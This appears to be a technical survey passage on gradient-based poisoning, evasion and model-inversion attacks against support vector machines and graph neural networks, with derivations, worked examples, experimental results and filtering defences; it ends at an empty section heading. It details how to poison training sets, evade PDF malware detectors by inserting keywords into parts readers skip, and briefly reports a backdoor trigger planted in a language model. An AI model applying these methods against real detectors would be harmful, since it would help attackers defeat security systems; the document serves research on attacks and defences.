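# Gradient ascent attacks on support vector machines and graph models, and the limits of the defences

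## Support vector machines, graph models and gradient ascent

In a gradient ascent attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker repeatedly changes something they control, or a guess at something hidden, in the direction that most increases their objective. This section covers attacks on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes of data by the widest possible margin, and graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify the members of a network partly by their connections. Attacks on either kind of model make it err or recover confidential data used to train it.

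These models often handle data that somebody has a reason to falsify or steal. Security engineers adopted SVMs for malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes these fields as an arms race. In 2006, spammers began to hide their text inside images. Filter designers responded with character recognition, spammers added visual noise to defeat it, and researchers then turned to classifiers that used the image's visual features. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including fraud detection, medicine, recommendation and social networks. Fraudsters want to look like honest account holders, patients want their diagnoses kept private, and in a social network even the existence of a connection can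 be secret.

### The support vector machine

An SVM gives each input x a score

g(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight per feature and b is an offset. It predicts class +1 if the score is zero or more and class −1 otherwise. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary. The margin is the strip around it where the score lies between −1 and 1, and since that strip reaches 1/‖w‖ to either side, small weights mean a wide margin. Training chooses w and b to minimise

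½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is the label of training point i, either +1 or −1. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and it grows in a straight line as the point crosses the margin and the boundary. The penalty C sets the price of such violations: a large C makes the SVM fit its training data closely, while a small C accepts more violations in exchange for a wider margin.

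In the solution, w is a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where each weight αᵢ is between 0 and C. The points fall into three groups according to their weights, and Biggio and colleagues use these groups to derive their attacks.

| Group | Weight | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Margin support vectors | between 0 and C | exactly on the edge of the margin |
| Error support vectors | C | inside the margin or on the wrong side |
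| Reserve points | 0 | on the correct side, beyond the margin |

An SVM trained with C = 1 on four points on a line, with −3 and −1 in class −1 and 1 and 3 in class +1, has w = 1 and b = 0, so its boundary is at 0. The points at −1 and 1 are margin support vectors with weight ½ each. The outer two are reserve points, and deleting them or moving them further out doesn't change the classifier. But moving the point at 1 to 2 shifts the boundary to 0.5.

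A mislabelled point deep inside the other class usually becomes an error support vector. Its weight cannot exceed C, but it contributes that weight times its position to w, so a distant point can still tilt the boundary a lot. The 2012 SVM poisoning attack moves such a point.

Many datasets have no good straight boundary. A kernel k(x, x′) handles these by computing the dot product that two inputs would have in a richer feature space, without constructing that space. The score becomes g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. Scoring a new input this way requires the support vectors, so a kernel SVM in its usual form stores some of its training records.

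### Graphs and graph convolution

Two matrices describe a graph with n nodes. The n × n adjacency matrix A has a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of features per node. In Cora, a standard test graph, the 2,708 nodes are documents, the 5,429 edges are citations, and 1,433 features per node record the words in the document.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed the graph convolutional network (GCN), a GNN with an especially simple layer:

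H′ = ReLU(Â H W), where Âᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ).

Here Ã is the adjacency matrix with a 1 added for each node's link to itself, and dᵢ is the number of node i's neighbours, counting itself. H holds the current features (X at the first layer), W holds trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each node roughly averages its own features with those of its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours that have many connections, though the weights need not sum to exactly one. It then applies a linear map that all nodes share.

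Suppose three nodes stand in a line, P–Q–R, with feature values 0, 0 and 6 respectively. Let W = 1. After one layer, Q has the value 6/√6, about 2.45, and P still has 0. After a second layer, P has the value 1, because information from R has travelled two steps. If we add an edge between P and R, every node has d = 3, and P reaches 6/3 = 2 after the first layer. The new edge changes P's value even though the input features stay the same. An attacker can therefore change a prediction by changing edges. Because the model's outputs depend on the edges, they also contain information about them.

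Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and ended with a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. They trained the model on Cora and two similar citation networks with only 20 labelled nodes per class, but gave it every node's features and every edge. Using the edges can improve accuracy considerably. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN, against 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignored the edges.

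Label propagation, an older method from the early 2000s, spreads known labels along the edges until joined nodes agree as far as possible. Methods in this family penalise every edge whose two ends receive different predictions. This works under homophily, when joined nodes tend to have similar features or labels, but Kipf and Welling object that an edge need not mean similarity. Label propagation and GCNs are still closely related. *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) treats node classification with a GCN as a label propagation task that starts from labelled seed nodes.

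### Gradient ascent and projection

The gradient of an objective is the list of its slopes, one for each quantity the attacker can vary. Gradient ascent computes the slopes, takes a small step uphill, and repeats. Usually some values are not allowed, so after any step that leaves the allowed region, the attacker moves to the nearest allowed point, a correction called projection.

Suppose the attacker's gain from setting one feature to x is 10x − x², and the application keeps x between 0 and 4. The slope is 10 − 2x. The search starts at x = 1 with a step size of 0.2. The slope there is 8, so x moves by 1.6 to 2.6. The slope is now 4.8, and x moves to 3.56. The next step, with a slope of 2.88, would take x to about 4.14, so projection returns it to 4. Any further step would also overshoot and be returned to 4, so the search stops. The gain has risen from 9 to 24. Without the limit, the maximum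 would have been 25, at x = 5.

With many features, the allowed region might be a range for each feature or a cap on the total change, and the application often determines its shape. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily insert new objects into a PDF file but can hardly remove one without corrupting the file. An attack on a PDF malware detector is therefore allowed only to increase the feature counts.

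Most attack objectives have several peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever is near the starting point, even if another is higher, so attackers often restart from several places. Graphs add another difficulty because an edge is either present or absent, while gradient ascent makes fractional changes. Attackers handle this by letting the entries of the adjacency matrix take fractional values and rounding at the end, or by using the gradient only to rank which edges to flip. To lower a number, such as the score that marks a file as malicious, attackers use gradient descent, which is the same procedure with the sign reversed.

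### Raising error and recovering data

Attackers can use gradients for two different goals. In poisoning, the attacker changes a training point to increase the retrained model's error on other data, so each step has to account for how the change affects training. In evasion, the model stays fixed and the attacker changes an input until the model misclassifies it.

The other goal is to recover confidential data. In model inversion, the attacker repeatedly adjusts a guess at the training data, using gradient ascent to improve its fit with what the model reveals. The attack doesn't change the model, and the owner may never notice it. GraphMI, an attack from 2021, uses this method to recover a hidden adjacency matrix. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses "model inversion" to mean recovering a typical member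 of a class, such as a representative face, whereas researchers working on graphs use it to mean recovering actual edges.

A defence against one kind of attack may not help against another, and can even make it easier. Adversarial training, the best-known defence against evasion, adds evasive inputs with their correct labels to the training data. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found that it made model inversion feasible on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which researchers had thought intractable. Their explanation is that an ordinary network responds strongly to many unrecognisable inputs, and a gradient search ends up at one of these. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that all six robust training methods it studied raised the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether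 a given record was in the training set.

The direction of the effect is less certain than those two results suggest. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) discusses a theory that robust features are the visually meaningful ones and therefore useful for reconstruction, but describes its own result for adversarial training as surprising given that theory and the 2019 finding. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) found that, on census data, adversarial training changed an attacker's success at inferring race or sex by only about two percentage points.

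Privacy defences sometimes give limited protection against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor, a trigger word that forces the attacker's chosen label, in a language model with 67,349 training records. They then trained the model with a privacy method that limits each record's influence.

| Poisoned records | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, strict private training |
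|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | about 100% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

Limiting each record's influence does little once thousands of records push the model in the same direction. The survey *SoK* (2023) describes one of the more favourable cases, in which privacy noise on image pixels yields a certificate, a proof that no sufficiently small change to the input can alter the prediction. None of these experiments used a GNN, so the only lesson that safely applies to GNNs is the general one that a defender has to test each goal separately.

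### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring the attacker to know the training data and training settings as well. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit queries and read the answers, but can still estimate gradients from small changes in the model's scores. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the result on the original model.

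White-box assumptions give a worst case, though they may look too generous to the attacker. Biggio and colleagues warn against instead basing security on secrets that nobody can be sure of keeping.

An adaptive attack exploits full knowledge of the defence. If a defence works by flattening the gradient, for example, an adaptive attacker replaces the flat part with a smooth approximation and performs gradient ascent on it. Many defences have passed tests against standard attacks but failed against adaptive ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that circumvented 13 published defences against evasion and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting evasive inputs.

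### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a randomised procedure M, such as a training algorithm that adds noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure, set to zero in the pure form of the definition. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. The limit rises to 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. In practice, people often choose large budgets. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61.

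The classic way to meet the definition is to calculate the most that one record can change the result, then add random noise in proportion to that amount divided by ε. One patient can change a count of patients by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the hospital adds noise of scale 2 from the Laplace distribution, which is shaped like a bell with a sharp peak. The guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other record and the whole procedure except its random draws. It protects only individual records, not facts about the population as a whole.

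Applying differential privacy to graphs requires deciding what counts as one record. Edge-level differential privacy compares graphs that differ in a single edge, so it hides whether two particular people are connected. Node-level differential privacy compares graphs that differ in one node, with its features and all its edges, so it hides whether a person is in the data.

Edge-level privacy is much weaker than node-level privacy. Under pure differential privacy, the budget for a group of records is the sum of the individual budgets. For someone with 50 friends, an edge-level guarantee of ε = 0.1 becomes ε = 5 for all their connections together, so the probability of an output can change by a factor of up to about 148 instead of 1.11. The guarantee also does not cover that person's features. Node-level privacy covers both, but it needs more noise, because in a GNN one node's features affect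 the outputs of its neighbours and of their neighbours in turn.

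## Gradient attacks on support vector machines, 2012 to 2014

Companies that train malware detectors often collect samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines left open to attack. An attacker who cannot access the training database can still send files to these sources. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) asked how much damage such an attacker could do to an SVM by adding a single training point, and used gradient ascent to choose that point. Evasion attacks on trained SVMs followed a year later.

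### The poisoning objective

The attacker chooses a label y_c for the attack point and keeps it fixed, so only the position x_c remains to be found. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and also holds a validation set, which is a separate collection of labelled examples from the same source. The aim is to maximise the hinge loss on that set after retraining:

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ g(xₖ)).

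Here g is the score of an SVM trained on the original data plus the attack point. The attacker uses a validation set because the goal is to cause errors on new data. The attacker uses the hinge loss instead of the number of errors because the number of errors stays flat and then jumps as the boundary moves, so it has no useful slope.

The attack point does not appear in this sum. It affects the loss only through the weights and the offset, which are learned in training. To find the slope of L, the attacker therefore needs to know how the solution to the training optimisation problem changes when the attack point moves. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give this as the reason poisoning attacks are harder to derive than evasion attacks.

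### How the SVM responds to a moving point

Let Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and let mᵢ = yᵢ g(xᵢ) − 1 be the amount by which point i clears the edge of the margin. Then

mᵢ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ αⱼ + yᵢ b − 1.

In a trained SVM, mᵢ is positive for reserve points, zero for margin support vectors and negative for error support vectors. The weights αⱼ also have the same total in each class, so Σⱼ yⱼ αⱼ = 0. These optimality conditions must still hold after the attack point moves and the SVM is retrained.

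Suppose that the attack point is an error support vector and moves a tiny distance along one coordinate, and that no point changes group. Then only the offset b and the weights of the margin support vectors can change, since all other weights stay at 0 or C. Let the subscript s stand for the margin support vectors, and let ∂ stand for the rate of change as the attack point moves. Since m must stay at zero for every margin support vector, and the weights must stay in balance,

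Q_ss ∂α_s + y_s ∂b + α_c ∂Q_sc = 0,

y_sᵀ ∂α_s = 0.

This is an ordinary system of linear equations with as many equations as unknowns. If Q_ss has an inverse, we can set v = Q_ss⁻¹ y_s and ζ = y_sᵀ v, and the solution is

∂α_s = −(α_c/ζ)(ζ Q_ss⁻¹ − v vᵀ) ∂Q_sc,

∂b = −(α_c/ζ) vᵀ ∂Q_sc.

The effect on validation point k is then

∂mₖ = α_c ∂Qₖc + Qₖs ∂α_s + yₖ ∂b.

The first term is the direct pull of the attack point. The other two come from the rest of the SVM adjusting to it. Substituting the solution gives the gradient of the objective, with the sum running over the validation points that have a positive loss:

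∂L = −α_c Σₖ (Mₖ ∂Q_sc + ∂Qₖc), where Mₖ = −(1/ζ)[Qₖs(ζ Q_ss⁻¹ − v vᵀ) + yₖ vᵀ].

The 2012 paper prints this formula without the leading minus sign, but the definition of L requires it, because the loss rises when mₖ falls.

The attack point's position enters only through the derivatives of Q, and so through the kernel. Each derivative of Qᵢc is yᵢ y_c times the matching entry below.

| Kernel | k(xᵢ, x_c) | Gradient with respect to x_c |
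|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ·x_c | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (xᵢ·x_c + r)^p | p(xᵢ·x_c + r)^(p−1) xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²) | 2γ k(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c) |

This was a practical advance over earlier attacks on kernel methods, which had constructed their points in the kernel's feature space, where an attacker cannot submit them. These derivatives let the attacker search directly over pixels or word counts.

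### A worked example

Ten training points lie at (1, 0) with label +1, and ten lie at (−1, 0) with label −1. The penalty is C = 0.1. The clean SVM has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and each training point has a weight of 0.05. A positive test point at (1, 3) gets a score of 1.

The attacker adds one point at (1, u) with label −1. As long as u² is below 20, the solution is w = (1, −0.1u) and b = 0, which satisfies the optimality conditions. The attack point has the maximum weight of 0.1, the ten positive points have 0.06 each and the ten clean negative points have 0.05 each, so the weights in each class sum to 0.6. All twenty clean points sit exactly on the edge of the margin. The attack point's score is 1 − 0.1u², which stays above −1 until u² reaches 20, so the point remains an error support vector over this range.

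The gradient follows from the equations above if we treat each group of ten identical points as one point with their combined weight. Q_ss has no inverse here, but the linear system still has a single solution. Suppose the validation set is only the point (1, 3). If the attack point moves up, the direct term is 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. The clean points have a second coordinate of zero, so their weights do not change, and the loss rises by 0.3 per unit. If the attack point moves right, the direct term is −0.1, but the combined weight of each group rises by 0.05, which adds 0.1 and cancels the direct term. The gradient therefore points straight up.

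At u = 4 the test point scores 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, and the SVM misclassifies it. The clean training points still score 1 and −1, and the attack point scores −0.6, which agrees with its false label. The SVM therefore makes no errors on its training data, so checking only the training accuracy would not reveal the attack.

When u² exceeds 20, the attack point reaches the edge of the margin and becomes a margin support vector. Its weight then falls as 2/u², and the second component of w becomes −2/u.

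| u | Weight of attack point | w | Score of (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | (1, −0.2) | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | (1, −0.4) | −0.2 |
| 4.47 | 0.1 | (1, −0.447) | −0.34 |
| 10 | 0.02 | (1, −0.2) | 0.4 |

The attack is strongest at about u = 4.47, but at u = 10 the SVM classifies the test point correctly again.

### The algorithm, small steps and stalling

The full attack repeats the gradient calculation and retrains the SVM after every move:

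1. Train the SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a point from the class under attack and flip its label. This is the starting position.
3. Retrain with the attack point included.
4. Compute the gradient on the validation set, scale it to length one, and move the attack point a small fixed distance along it.
5. If the point has left the allowed region, project it back.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the validation loss stops rising by more than a set threshold.

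For step 3, Biggio and colleagues used an incremental method from 2001 that updates the previous solution, which is cheaper than training from scratch.

The steps must be small because the gradient holds only while every point stays in its group. In the worked example, an attacker at u = 1 who relied on the slope of 0.3 to jump to u = 10 would expect the test point to score −2. It would score 0.4, because the attack point changes from an error support vector into a margin support vector on the way. It is hard to calculate in advance how far the attack point can move before some point changes group. A line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps the best, would need a lot of computation to update the SVM for each large trial step. The 2012 attack therefore takes many tiny steps of equal length.

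The attack stalls if its point becomes a reserve point, because every term of the gradient contains the factor α_c, which is zero for reserve points. For example, an attack point at (−3, 0) with label −1 would lie well beyond the margin on its own side, so its gradient would be zero. The attacker therefore starts with a mislabelled point deep in the other class. The attack can still stall later, because ascent tends to move the point towards the class named by its label.

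Gradient ascent also needs a limit on how far the attack point can move. For linear kernels, Biggio and colleagues treat the error surface as unbounded and stop the search when the point gets too far from the data. They tested this on two overlapping clouds of 25 training points each, and computed the whole error surface by retraining the SVM for every position on a grid. With a linear kernel, the attack point moved to the corner of the permitted square. With an RBF kernel, it stopped inside the square at a good local maximum, which happened to also cause the most classification errors.

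### What one point did on MNIST

The main test used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. They trained each SVM on 100 images, gave the attacker 500 validation images, and measured the damage on about 2,000 test images per digit.

A single attack image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Much of this increase came from following the gradient, since the first iteration of each run, a random image with a flipped label, caused much less error than the final image. During the attack, the lower stroke of a 7 straightened to resemble a 1, and the lower part of a 9 grew rounder, like that of an 8.

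Biggio and colleagues explain in their 2014 chapter that those figures come from running the single-point attack from five starting images and keeping the best result. When they added points one after another without restarts and averaged over many random training sets, the attacker needed to control 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. Keeping the best of five isn't unrealistic, because an attacker who knows the training data can do the same. But a typical attack image causes less than 15–20% error, and the results varied widely between runs.

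The small training set matters even more, because one image in about a hundred is 1% of the data and an SVM trained on so few examples is easy to change. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticise earlier evaluations for using very small subsamples of MNIST and not comparing competing attacks. They ran four newer attacks on undefended linear SVMs, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and recorded the strongest result on each dataset.

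| Dataset | Rise in test error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | less than 4 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | less than 4 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | about 9 |
| Enron (spam and ordinary email) | over 30 |

The four attacks performed about equally well on most datasets, so the damage depends mainly on the data. Suya and colleagues proved that a linear classifier resists even the best possible poisoning when its classes lie far apart compared with their spread and the region open to poisoned points is small. In the worked example, the test point changes class only when u passes 3.33, so a rule that kept every feature below 3 would have shrunk that region enough to prevent the change. A data filter can shrink it in the same way.

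The 2012 experiment showed that the gradient is correct and useful, but the experiment overstates the danger for digit recognition. The Enron result is more worrying because spam filters learn from messages that spammers can send.

Poisoning an SVM this way is also slow. The open-source Python library SecML includes the 2012 attack, and its tutorial *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* adds 20 poisoned points to 100 training points from two overlapping clusters. This lowers the accuracy of an RBF SVM from 94% to 88%. According to the tutorial, more poisoned points would do more damage but make the optimisation much slower.

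### Evasion with gradient descent

Evasion needs much less machinery, because the SVM stays fixed and the attacker only has to lower the score of one input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, state the problem as

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ is the original malicious input, d measures how much the attacker has changed it, and d_max is the limit. A positive score means malicious. It might seem enough to push the score just below zero, but the defender could then catch the input by moving the threshold slightly. The attack therefore looks for the lowest score within the limit.

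For a linear SVM the gradient of the score is simply w, the same everywhere. Suppose a malicious file scores 2 and each extra copy of some keyword lowers the score by 0.3. Seven copies bring it to −0.1, and the attacker needs no search at all. With an RBF kernel the gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ).

Going down this slope moves the input away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones, and the nearest support vectors usually have the most influence. When features are whole numbers, such as keyword counts, the attacker changes the feature with the largest slope among those that are allowed to change in the right direction.

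Descent can fail on a kernel SVM by wandering into a region with no training data. Far from every support vector, all the RBF kernel values approach zero and the score approaches b. If b is positive, the input remains classified as malicious, and the surface around it is too flat to show a way out. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a density term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

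The sum runs over n known legitimate examples, and k is a bump centred on each one, with its width set by h. The term rewards inputs that lie where legitimate examples are common, and λ sets how much this counts against the score. The paper calls this mimicry. The input takes a longer path because it no longer follows the steepest descent of the score, but it is less likely to get stuck.

They illustrated the difference with a linear SVM that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Without the density term, the attack changed a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7, though the image barely resembled one. With the term included at λ = 10, the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

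### The PDF malware test

The realistic test used 500 malicious PDF files and 500 harmless ones, split five times into halves for training and testing. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects inside a file, with each count capped at 100. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

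Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, whatever the value of C. Because the gradient of a linear SVM is constant, the attack raised one keyword's count to its cap before starting on the next. The first was usually /Linearized, which appears mainly in legitimate files. Others, such as /Comment and /PageLayout, are just as easy to insert.

SVMs with an RBF kernel resisted the attack somewhat better. Adding the density term made the attack less successful against linear SVMs, because the longer path used up the allowed number of keywords. Against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, the term raised the success rate considerably, because gradient descent without it had been getting stuck.

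Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two RBF SVMs on the same simple dataset, with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent from two starting points reached the boundary of the first SVM. On the second, whose kernel is much narrower, the inputs moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps. On digits and spam, they found a point at which a small decrease in γ made the attack succeed much more often. They conclude that a narrower kernel can make an SVM more robust to gradient descent without reducing its accuracy. But a stalled search is weak evidence that no evasive input exists nearby, since the density term had already helped descents that stalled for a similar reason succeed.

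### Attackers without the model or its data

Both attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows a great deal about the target. For evasion, Biggio and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained SVM nor its training data. This attacker collects 100 files, submits them to the detector, and trains a substitute SVM, called a surrogate, on its answers.

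The surrogate attack succeeded only slightly less often than the attack with full knowledge. It worked about as well when the attacker used the files' true labels instead of querying the detector, because the detector classified nearly all the files correctly. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, since the 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training files.

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* removed that advantage by attacking PDFrate, a public online service for detecting malicious PDF files. PDFrate used a random forest, a vote among 1,000 decision trees, which has no gradient to follow. The service had 202 features, of which the researchers could reconstruct 135 and modify 68. They trained an RBF SVM as a surrogate, ran the attack on it with the density term included, and built real files from the results. They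 placed the added content in a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scanned.

The attack started with 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%. Afterwards, the median score was about 34% when the surrogate had learned from independently collected files, and 29% when it had learned from PDFrate's training data. The attack worked with the first surrogate even though that surrogate classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. Knowing the training data therefore helped, but much less than knowing the features.

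The feature values that a gradient attack calculates may not correspond to any real file, and in this experiment they often didn't. For one file, the calculated values included a negative file size and an author name that had length 0 but contained letters and digits. The researchers therefore changed each feature as far as they could. The resulting files differed somewhat from the calculated optimum, but a separate malware analysis service confirmed that they were still malicious, and most scored below 50%.

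For poisoning, the assumption is harder to drop. The 2012 paper admits that knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic and suggests using a substitute dataset from the same source, but the 2014 chapter still leaves that test to future work. Demontis and colleagues later carried it out for several kinds of model, including linear and RBF SVMs, with an attacker who could not even query the target. Their analysis starts from a simple approximation. If the attacker moves a point a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the attacker's objective on the real model rises by about

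ε × (length of the real model's gradient) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At 60 degrees the attacker keeps half the effect of a white-box step. At 90 degrees nothing is left. The experiments confirmed that both quantities matter, for poisoning as well as evasion. They also showed that simpler surrogates usually work better, because their loss surfaces are smoother and vary less from one training sample to another. Ignorance of the training data is therefore a weak protection if an attacker can collect similar data.

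### Control of the labels

Poisoning depends much more on the false label. If a trusted person labels the attack point at (1, 4) in the worked example as +1, the point lies exactly on the correct edge of the margin. The SVM then keeps w = (1, 0) and the test point still scores 1, so the attack has no effect.

Biggio and colleagues name the attacker's need to control labels as an important practical limitation of their method. A spammer can send any message to a filter that learns from its users, but cannot make those users mark it as legitimate. The attack point would have to mislead the labeller as well as the SVM, and the 2012 method does not require this. The MNIST images suggest that misleading both is sometimes possible, since an honest person might mislabel a 7 that has been altered to look more like a 1, but the experiment did not ask people to label the images.

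The limitation is weakest where labels come automatically from the source of the data. If a company treats everything its honeypot catches as malware, an attacker can send harmless-looking files to the honeypot and have them labelled malicious. The attacker then controls one of the two labels, which is enough for the 2012 attack.

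## Defences against poisoning and evasion of support vector machines

The 2012 attack adds a mislabelled point that tilts the decision boundary. A defender can try to remove such points before training, or change the training to reduce their influence. Most published defences filter out points. These filters often stop attacks that don't account for them, but attackers who plan for the filter have been much more successful.

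### Testing each point on trusted data

Nelson and colleagues proposed one of the earliest defences, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), in 2008. The defender trains a model on a small trusted dataset, adds one new point, and trains again. If the second model does noticeably worse on held-out examples, the defender rejects the point.

In the previous section's worked example, the attack point at (1, 4) makes the SVM misclassify the test point at (1, 3) but none of the clean training points. RONI would therefore detect the attack point only if the held-out examples included a point like (1, 3). RONI also tests points one at a time, so several points that each do little harm could pass and do damage together. It needs one extra training run per new point, or 4,137 runs for a dataset the size of the Enron email collection.

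Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out a difficulty with all defences that need trusted data. A defender who has plenty of it can simply train on that data alone. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a defence could work with only a small amount and not reject unusual but honest points.

### Bagging

Bagging trains many classifiers, each on a random sample of the training data drawn with replacement, and combines their predictions by vote. As a defence, it is meant to keep a few poisoned points out of most samples, but how well it does so depends heavily on the sample size. If one of 100 training points is poisoned, a sample of 100 draws excludes it only 37% of the time, so most of the classifiers still train on it. A sample of 50 draws excludes it 61% of the time. With five poisoned points, however, only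 8% of 50-draw samples contain none of them.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested bagging against poisoning in 2011, a year before the gradient attack on SVMs. In *Curie*, Laishram and Phoha (2016) object that this defence needed between 3 and 50 classifiers, which multiplies the computation needed for training, and that it was not tested against attacks that optimise the poisoned points.

### Bounded losses

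The hinge loss has no upper limit, so an SVM will tilt its boundary a long way to reduce the loss on one badly misclassified point. The ramp loss puts a ceiling on it, for example

min(1, max(0, 1 − y g(x))).

Once a point's loss reaches 1, moving the boundary further from it doesn't increase the loss, so training can leave the point misclassified. In the worked example with the attack point at (1, 4), the SVM can keep its original boundary or tilt it towards the attack point. The total training objective for each boundary is as follows.

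| Solution | With hinge loss | With ramp loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original, w = (1, 0) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tilted, w = (1, −0.4) | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The tilted boundary has the lower objective under the hinge loss, and the original boundary has the lower objective under the ramp loss. But the ramp objective is not convex. Both solutions are local minima, and a training run that starts near the tilted one will stay there. The attacker can also adapt by moving the point to (1, 5). The SVM can then fit the point with zero loss, and the tilted solution, with an objective value of 0.58, becomes the better one under the ramp loss too. The test point at (1, 3) is still misclassified.

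In theory, a bounded loss could greatly limit the damage from poisoning. Koh and colleagues note that if training could directly minimise the number of errors, an attacker who controlled a fraction ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, or about 3.1 percentage points when ε is 3%. However, this minimisation is computationally intractable in the worst case, and an attacker might steer a non-convex substitute towards a bad local minimum. Koh and colleagues suggest bounded losses as a direction for research but did not test them.

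### Curie

Laishram and Phoha built Curie specifically against the gradient ascent attack. It uses the fact that a poisoned point often looks like an ordinary member of one class but has the label of the other. The filter has four steps:

1. Reduce the number of features and group the points into clusters, ignoring their labels.
2. Add the label to each point as an extra feature, multiplied by a large weight ω.
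3. Compute each point's average squared distance to a sample of ten points from its own cluster.
4. Remove points whose average is unusually large, more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose 2% of the points in a cluster have false labels. The extra feature adds about 0.98ω² to the average distance of a poisoned point, but only 0.02ω² to that of a clean one. If the two labels were equally common in the cluster, the feature would add about the same to both, and the filter could not distinguish poisoned points from clean ones.

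The main test used a linear SVM with C = 1 and 2,500 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. Laishram and Phoha generated the poisoned images with the 2012 attack.

| Poisoned images added | Accuracy without Curie | Accuracy with Curie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 25 (1%) | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 75 (3%) | 93.4% | 99.1% |
| 125 (5%) | 85.1% | 99.0% |

With three digit classes and 125 poisoned images, the Curie defence raised accuracy from 91.8% to 96.1%. The Curie paper measured accuracy by cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, and describes no separate clean test set. If the test portions contained poisoned images, some of the drop in accuracy without Curie came from counting the classifier's answers on those images as errors.

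With 2% poison, every value of the weight ω tested from 1,000 to 5,000 gave 99.2% accuracy. At 10,000, accuracy fell to 91.7%, worse than the 95.7% without any filter.

Laishram and Phoha call Curie lightweight but give no run times. It needs one round of clustering and ten distance calculations per point, which should take far less computation than RONI's retraining. They did not test an adaptive attack, such as placing a tight group of poisoned points far from the other data. These points would form their own cluster, and Curie would keep them because they would have the same label and lie close together.

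### Distance filters and a bound on the damage

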